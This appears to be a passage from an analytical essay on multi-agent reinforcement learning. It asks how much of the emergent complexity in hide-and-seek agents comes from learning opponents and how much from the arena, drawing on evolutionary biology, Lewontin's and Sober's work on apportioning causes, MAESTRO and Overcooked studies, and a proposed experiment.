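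Baker and colleagues take these figures as a sign that larger teams divide labor. However, two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. Each hider also locks fewer boxes as the team grows. If a lone hider locks 100 boxes in a given number of games, each member of a pair locks about 63, and each member of a trio about 45. The hiders may be getting in each other's way, or there may be too few boxes left to lock. For example, if a lone hider already locks three boxes out of four, even perfect teamwork can raise the total by only a third.

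A better test would compare a team of hiders that had only trained alone with a team that had trained together. If the team that had trained together locked more boxes, the difference would show what those hiders had learned about working together.

Even good teamwork would be only a small part of social life. Dunbar and Shultz emphasize how hard it is to keep a group together. Some animals need to go on feeding while others want to rest, and unless some give way, the group drifts apart. Hiders have no such conflicts, because they all receive the same reward. They can't gain by letting a teammate do the work, and they have no reason to deceive, punish or reward one another.

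The agents also have no lasting relationships. The teams change from game to game, and the agents all run the same policy, so none can earn a reputation or remember who helped it last time. They have no rank to defend and can't form an alliance against a teammate. Such relationships may matter a good deal in animals. Blackburn and colleagues cite earlier work on the same magpies in which birds that received more aggression from their own group did better on an associative learning task, while birds that started more aggression tended to do worse.

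Hiders don't need to imitate each other either, because they all share the same parameters. If one happens to find a good way to close a doorway, training changes those parameters for all of them. Social learning also spreads useful behavior among animals, but an animal has to watch and copy others to benefit, while hiders benefit without having to learn how to learn from each other.

Researchers could add some of this to the game without changing the arena, for example by giving each hider its own reward for staying out of sight and letting the same individuals meet over many games. A hider would then have to decide whether to let a teammate into its fort, and the teammate could remember being shut out.

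### Walls that opponents built

A fort is harder to classify because it is a physical obstacle, but hiders build it only because they have opponents. Biologists call it niche construction when organisms change their surroundings in ways that affect later selection. Browne describes how Sterelny extends the idea to information. People make their surroundings easier to learn from, for example with signs and symbols, and later generations inherit the improvements. The hiders similarly change the arena, but they do it to obstruct the seekers' view.

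Forts also change what training rewards. Once most hiders build them, seekers that can climb do better than seekers that only chase. But each game begins with a new arena, so hiders have to build new forts rather than inherit old ones. In the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues, by contrast, dead agents left biomass on the beach for later generations to collect.

Spurrett recounts Richard Dawkins's argument that a spider's web or a beaver's dam is part of the animal's phenotype, the traits its genes produce, even though it lies outside the body. By analogy, a fort is as much a product of the hiders' policy as their movements are. On this view, a seeker that climbs into a fort is still dealing with an opponent.

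Within a single game, though, a locked box is much like any other wall to a seeker, because it doesn't move when the seeker approaches. Forts change in response to seekers only over the course of training, as hiders learn to build differently. Researchers could separate the effect of the barrier from that of the hiders' adaptation by placing forts recorded from earlier games in new arenas and keeping them fixed throughout training. If seekers learned to use ramps just as well, they would have needed the barrier but not hiders that were still adapting. The lone seeker that learned to climb into a room with an immobile hider suggests that seekers might learn just as well against fixed forts.

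### An adversary that works through the world

In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025), one side acts only by creating things for the other side to deal with. Four defenders stand at one end of a grid with 10 lanes, each 30 tiles long. They can move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability. At the other end, an attacker with limited energy creates hostile units and chooses each unit's lane, health, speed, range and other traits. The attacker cannot control the units after creating them. They follow fixed rules, moving forward and stopping to attack any defender within range in their lane. The attacker wins if a unit gets past the defenders or any defender dies.

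Hill calls this generating worlds, which is generous because the attacker can't change the terrain. Hill leaves placing obstacles to future work. Still, the defenders never face the attacker itself, only units that don't learn.

The table shows how often four strategies appeared after 500 training games, averaged over 100 runs. In the middle column, only the side that uses the strategy was trained, and its opponent acted at random.

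| Strategy | Both sides learned | Only this side learned | Neither side learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker creates units on both flanks | 94.0% of games | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker places one unit behind another | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
| Defenders spread across the lanes | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders gather in one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |

The units followed the same rules in every condition, so the large differences must come from how the two sides chose their actions. An opponent can evidently shape the other side's strategies without facing it directly.

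Hill concludes that mutual adaptation is the main driver of these strategies, but random opponents are also very weak. The attacker beat random defenders in 14 timesteps on average, compared with 83 for defenders that had learned, so it had less need for tactics and less time to use them. Even per timestep, it attacked both flanks more than four times as often against learning defenders. To separate the effects of an opponent's skill from those of its adaptation, Hill would have to train one side against a strong opponent that had stopped learning.

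The measures are also loose. Hill describes the attacker as shielding a more damaging unit behind a tough one, but the count includes any unit created one timestep after another in the same lane, however weak the one in front. The study gives little evidence of a sequence like the one in hide-and-seek. Its curve of the defenders' survival time, which rises with repeated dips, illustrates the arms race and is not data from a training run.

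Kanitscheider and Edwards's teacher also arranged the world in response to the agents, but its reward depended on how much the agents still had to learn. Hill's attacker adapted to the learners too, but it was rewarded for beating the defenders. Of the two, only the attacker was hostile in Sterelny's sense.

### Which classification to use

Opponents that adapt are the most useful category for explaining why new strategies kept appearing. This category includes the seekers, the hiders and Hill's attacker, whether they act with their bodies or through objects. It is reasonable to call their pressure social here, as long as "social" means only that they respond.

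The same label would be misleading in an explanation of primate intelligence. The seekers resemble predators or, at most, hostile neighbors, so the six phases fit Wooster and colleagues' arms race better than Humphrey's account of life among companions. Only the teammates resemble companions, and they create few of the problems Humphrey had in mind.

It makes sense to treat the fort as part of the physical world when working out which skills a seeker needs to get into it, because the seeker has to move a ramp, line it up and climb it no matter who built the wall.

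## Can the growth in complexity be divided between the opponents and the world?

The opponents and the arena both contributed to the six phases, but their contributions may not be divisible into percentages, such as 70 percent opponents and 30 percent arena, because causes that depend on each other often have no separate shares. The word "drives" is also too vague to establish what the percentages would measure.

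### Starting, continuing and stopping

A factor can drive complexity by starting a change in behavior, by keeping changes coming, or by determining how far they can go. The seekers started one change when they used ramps to climb into the forts, which led the hiders to defend against ramps. But a change can also start without an opponent. In the experiments by Heess and colleagues, hurdles were enough to make lone walkers learn to jump.

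Strategies keep changing only if something makes each new one fail too. Opponents that learn can do this, unlike a fixed obstacle.

How far changes can go depends on which counter-strategies exist. After surf defense, the seekers seem to have none left.

Each meaning calls for a different experiment. To find out what starts a change, researchers can add one factor to a game in which behavior has settled. To find out what keeps changes coming, they can stop the opponents from learning halfway through training. To find out what sets the limit, they can wait until nothing new appears, then add either objects or better opponents. The opponents could matter a great deal in one experiment and very little in another, and a single percentage would not show that difference.

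### Two workers and one wall

Geneticists ran into the same problem when they tried to say how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, explains it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, a man who lays 600 of the 1,000 bricks has built 60 percent of the wall. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks, because the wall could not be built without both men.

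Opponents and boxes are more like the second pair of workers, because a hider needs boxes to build a fort and seekers to hide from.

Researchers often ask instead how much of the variation between cases is associated with variation in each cause, which they can answer, usually with analysis of variance. Lewontin objects that the answer holds only for the mix of cases in the sample. Even when genes can account for all the variation in a trait in one population, a simple change in the environment might still transform the trait.

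Suppose researchers trained agents in a hundred arenas, each with two ramps but different opponents. The opponents would account for all the systematic variation in ramp use and the ramps for none of it, even though removing the ramps would end ramp use.

Lewontin preferred to study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. More than thirty years after Lewontin's article, the philosopher Northcott extended the critique and argued that analysis of variance is a poor tool for measuring the relative strength of causes.

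When two causes act together, we can sometimes say how much of the effect each one produced. The philosopher Elliott Sober discusses when this is possible in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988). If gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, we can calculate the acceleration each produces without comparing that particle with others, and the two accelerations add up to the total. Sober separates the question of how much each cause contributes from the question of which cause makes more difference. The answer to the second question depends on which cases we compare.

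Experiments can check whether the effects of two factors add up by introducing the factors in different orders. If the effects add up, each factor has the same effect whatever the level of the other, and the order doesn't matter. If the order matters, there is no unique way to divide the result between them.

### Sharing out the phases

The randomization experiments allow this check for two features of the game, interior walls and team size. The combination still missing from the account so far is an arena with random walls and only one agent on each side. Baker and colleagues found all six phases there. Their four relevant settings, which otherwise had the same randomization, gave these numbers of phases:

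| | 1 to 3 agents per team | One against one |
|---|---|---|
| Random walls | 6 | 6 |
| No walls | 4 | 2 |

So smaller teams meant fewer phases only when the walls were gone.

How much the walls and the team sizes each contribute depends on which we change first. The simplest setting had two phases. Adding the walls first raises the number of phases to six, and varying the team sizes then adds none. Varying the team sizes first raises it from two to four, and the walls then add only two more. The effect of the walls is therefore either four phases or two, and the effect of team size is either zero or two.

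A common solution is to average over both orders. This gives the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together:

walls = ½ × [(6 − 2) + (6 − 4)] = 3

team size = ½ × [(4 − 2) + (6 − 6)] = 1

The two shares add up to the four phases gained, which works out to 75 percent for the walls and 25 percent for varied teams. There are several reasons not to trust these percentages.

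The method produces shares even when they mean nothing. If a wall needs one man to mix mortar and another to lay bricks, the method gives each man a 50 percent share, even if one worked for an hour and the other for a week.

Phases are also unequal units, because some took far more games to appear than others. If we score each setting by how many games the full arena needed to reach the same number of phases, the four settings get 458, 458, 110 and 25 million instead of 6, 6, 4 and 2. The same method then gives the walls a 90 percent share and team size 10 percent. The shares therefore depend heavily on the choice of measure, though this one is no better than counting phases. The phases may also differ between settings. In the poorest setting, the second phase was the use of boxes as movable shields, not fort building.

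Both settings with walls reached six phases, which Baker and colleagues think is probably the most this game allows. Varied teams might have added phases there if there had been more to discover. If a richer game had allowed eight phases with walls and varied teams, the walls would have added four phases and the teams two, regardless of which was introduced first. The shares would then be 67 percent for walls and 33 percent for teams. The shares might therefore depend on order because of the game's limit and not because of how walls and teams work together.

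We could not answer the main question even with perfect measurements, because all four settings contain learning opponents and movable boxes. Going from one seeker to three changes the form of the competition and the number of teammates, but doesn't test what happens without competition. The comparison also can't tell us what objects contribute, since it only covers two ways of enriching a game that already had them.

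### Percentages for the human brain

Biologists have quantified a similar division. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how females divide their energy between brain tissue, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body as they grow. A larger brain can hold more skills, and skills bring in more energy for growth and offspring. But brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain, so a larger brain isn't always an advantage.

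The females get their energy from four kinds of challenge:

- *Me versus nature*: an individual uses only its own skills, for example to find food.
- *Us versus nature*: two partners combine their skills.
- *Me versus you*: two individuals compete.
- *Us versus them*: two pairs compete.

González-Forero and Gardner varied the proportions of these challenges across the whole range, let the pattern of growth evolve for each mixture, and compared the resulting adults with real ones. The best match for modern humans was 60 percent "me versus nature", 30 percent "us versus nature" and 10 percent "us versus them", with no competition between individuals. This mixture produced an adult brain of about 1.28 kilograms, compared with roughly 1.3 in real women.

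The 60 percent is ecology's share of the challenges that individuals face, not the share of human brain growth that it caused. In the best-fitting version of the model, social challenges make the brain smaller. Cooperation, for example, makes up 30 percent of the challenges but reduces brain size, because an individual with a skilled partner can put less into its own brain. The best match for Neanderthals, whose brains were larger than ours, has fewer cooperative challenges (20 percent) and more solitary ones (80 percent).

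Competition doesn't work as Humphrey's ratchet would suggest either. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that rivals can match any gain in skill, so the gain brings in little extra energy, whereas the challenges of nature don't get harder in response. In some versions of the model, competition between groups sets off an arms race, but brain size then cycles or eventually collapses, because large-brained rivals make energy so hard to get that reproducing early becomes a better strategy than growing.

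The hide-and-seek agents could never face this choice. Their networks have a fixed size, and the agents use no energy to run them, so an arms race can't make intelligence take more energy than it's worth. This is one reason competition might produce more complexity in simulated agents than in animals.

### What the percentages assume

The model needs a series of assumptions to turn brain sizes into percentages, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) set out many of them in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. The model assumes that partners and rivals are always the same age as the individual, and that the mixture of challenges and the chance of survival stay the same throughout life. It also assumes that skills serve only to obtain energy. An ability that helped someone survive an attack or win a mate would therefore count only if it also brought in food, which leaves out much of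 what social theories are about.

The model has 26 parameters. Twelve have values estimated from data, such as the metabolic cost of brain tissue. The researchers adjusted five others by hand until the growth curves roughly fit. Three more set the proportions of four types of challenge, with the fourth proportion being whatever remains. The researchers chose the three values that best reproduced adult brain and body size. Because they fitted three numbers to two measurements, a close match is not very strong evidence by itself. The model also gets the timing of childhood and adolescence about right, which is more impressive, though it does less well on brain size early in life.

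Human-sized brains evolve in the model only under a further assumption, that the benefits of additional skill fall off slowly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could be responsible, because people who can learn from others' accumulated knowledge don't run out of useful things to learn. Culture depends on other people, so if they are right, ecological challenges enlarge the brain only under a condition that social life provides. That makes it doubtful that the growth can be divided into separate ecological and social shares. As McElreath points out, the model doesn't include cultural dynamics, so it can't be used to test this.

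In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) revised the explanation of why the brain grows in the model. He found that selection favours fertility, in the form of mature ovarian follicles, rather than larger brains directly. Brain size increases because it is genetically correlated with fertility. That correlation arises when individuals face a challenging ecology and, apparently, have cumulative culture. The mixture of 60, 30 and 10 percent still fit best.

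The model has a big advantage over a count of phases because it specifies how skill, energy and growth affect one another, so researchers can change one of these links and calculate the result. McElreath found some of the predictions sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and sees no clear implications for the evolution of intelligence in other species.

### Choosing worlds and opponents together

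Machine-learning researchers can choose training worlds and opponents separately if the best world is the same for every opponent. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) argue in *MAESTRO* that the best world usually depends on the opponent. For example, an empty arena may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hardest against one that defends.

They measure how much an agent still has to learn by its regret, the difference between the reward it gets and the reward the best possible policy would get in the same situation. Their invented example has three opponents and four worlds:

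| Regret | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

The most instructive pair is world 1 with opponent A, which has a regret of 0.6, although neither has the highest average regret. A designer who chose the world and the opponent separately would pick world 3 and opponent C, which do have the highest averages, and get a regret of 0.4.

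MAESTRO is a training method that looks for such pairs. It keeps past versions of the agent as opponents and stores a separate list of difficult worlds for each. Samvelyan and colleagues compared it with all six combinations of two existing ways of choosing worlds and three existing ways of choosing opponents. They trained agents in a game of laser tag in a maze and a two-car race, then tested them on courses designed by people, against opponents the agents hadn't trained with. MAESTRO's agents did better overall than those from all six combinations. They also beat specialists that had trained only on the test course.

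The best worlds changed as the opponents improved. In laser tag, MAESTRO at first chose larger mazes with more walls. Once the opponents were skilled, it kept the dense walls but went back to smaller mazes, where the agents met more often. The usefulness of a large maze therefore changed during a single training run.

Some of MAESTRO's advantage may come from how it chooses opponents rather than from matching worlds to them, since its selection rule differs from those in the six combinations. When it picked opponents at random or by win rate instead, the agents learned more slowly and were less robust. The study is good evidence that worlds and opponents interact, but it doesn't show how much either contributes to behavioral complexity, because it measured success in unfamiliar games and every condition had an opponent.

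In cooperative games, agents can benefit more from varied worlds than from varied partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents to prepare meals in the video game Overcooked. Some practiced in a single kitchen with many partners, and others practiced with copies of themselves in a huge number of computer-generated kitchens. The second group worked better with unfamiliar partners, even in kitchens that only the first group had trained in. In 100 kitchens new to both groups, the first group scored nothing.

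This is probably because cooperation removes the pressure to keep changing. Once two cooks settle on walking clockwise around a counter, neither gains by trying the other direction, whereas a competitor would look for a way to exploit the habit. In the cooperative game, new kitchens must provide the variety that opponents provide in hide-and-seek.

The result also depends on the measure. With human partners, agents trained by another method in the test kitchen scored higher than agents trained in many kitchens, but people rated the agents from many kitchens as better to work with. The study compares varied kitchens with varied partners but has no group that trained with both, so we can't tell whether the two kinds of variety add up, replace each other or work best together.

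### An experiment that would help

A better experiment on hide-and-seek would test a simple world and a rich one, each with opponents that are learning, frozen or absent. The simple world might have one box, and the rich one several boxes, ramps and locks. The layout would need to vary randomly by the same amount in both, so that the worlds differ only in richness.

All six conditions, including those without seekers, need the same reward. A hider could gain a point for each timestep it spends in the dark and lose one for each timestep in the light. In the conditions without seekers, lamps would move through the arena along preset routes. In the others, the seekers would carry the lamps. The hider would then have the same goal in every condition, and only the behavior of the lamps would differ.

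The frozen seekers would be policies saved from an earlier run, which could still chase a hider but wouldn't learn from losing. Some would have to be strong players, unlike the random opponents in Hill's study. A useful extra condition would introduce the saved seekers in the order they originally developed, so that the hiders face opponents that keep getting better, but not in response to anything these hiders do.

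To compare complexity, researchers could count how many ways of handling objects a hider depends on, by disabling one action at a time, such as locking a box or moving a ramp, and checking whether the hider's reward falls. This measure would work without opponents and wouldn't count pointless movement as complexity. Researchers should test every group against the same lamps and the same seekers, and report the lamp and seeker results separately, because hiders that trained with seekers will have an advantage against seekers.

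Precise estimates require many runs. An estimate of a success rate like the 60 percent for ramp use in Kanitscheider and Edwards's experiment has a standard error of about 28 percentage points with three runs and about 5 with 100. An interaction is harder to measure because it is a difference between two differences, so its error combines the errors of four conditions. Even with 100 runs in each condition, its standard error would be about 10 points. Six conditions would then take 600 runs, so the arenas would have to be small.

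Several results are possible, and some of them could occur together:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Hiders become as complex with preset lamps as with seekers | The physical problem was enough, and opponents weren't needed |
| Frozen seekers work as well as learning ones, and better than lamps | Hiders need opponents that react during a game, but not opponents that learn |
| Complexity stops growing with frozen seekers but continues with learning ones | The opponents' learning keeps changes coming |
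| With every kind of opponent, growth stops earlier in the poor world | The world limits how far changes can go |
| Learning seekers help much more in the rich world | Competition amplifies what the world offers, as the "curriculum magnifier" view holds, and there are no unique shares |
| Learning seekers add the same amount in both worlds | The two factors add up, and shares make sense |

The last result would justify assigning percentages to the opponents and the world, but only for the range of worlds in the experiment. In an arena with no movable objects, hiders couldn't learn to build a fort, however good the seekers were. If complexity didn't grow in any condition, the most likely explanation would be too little training.
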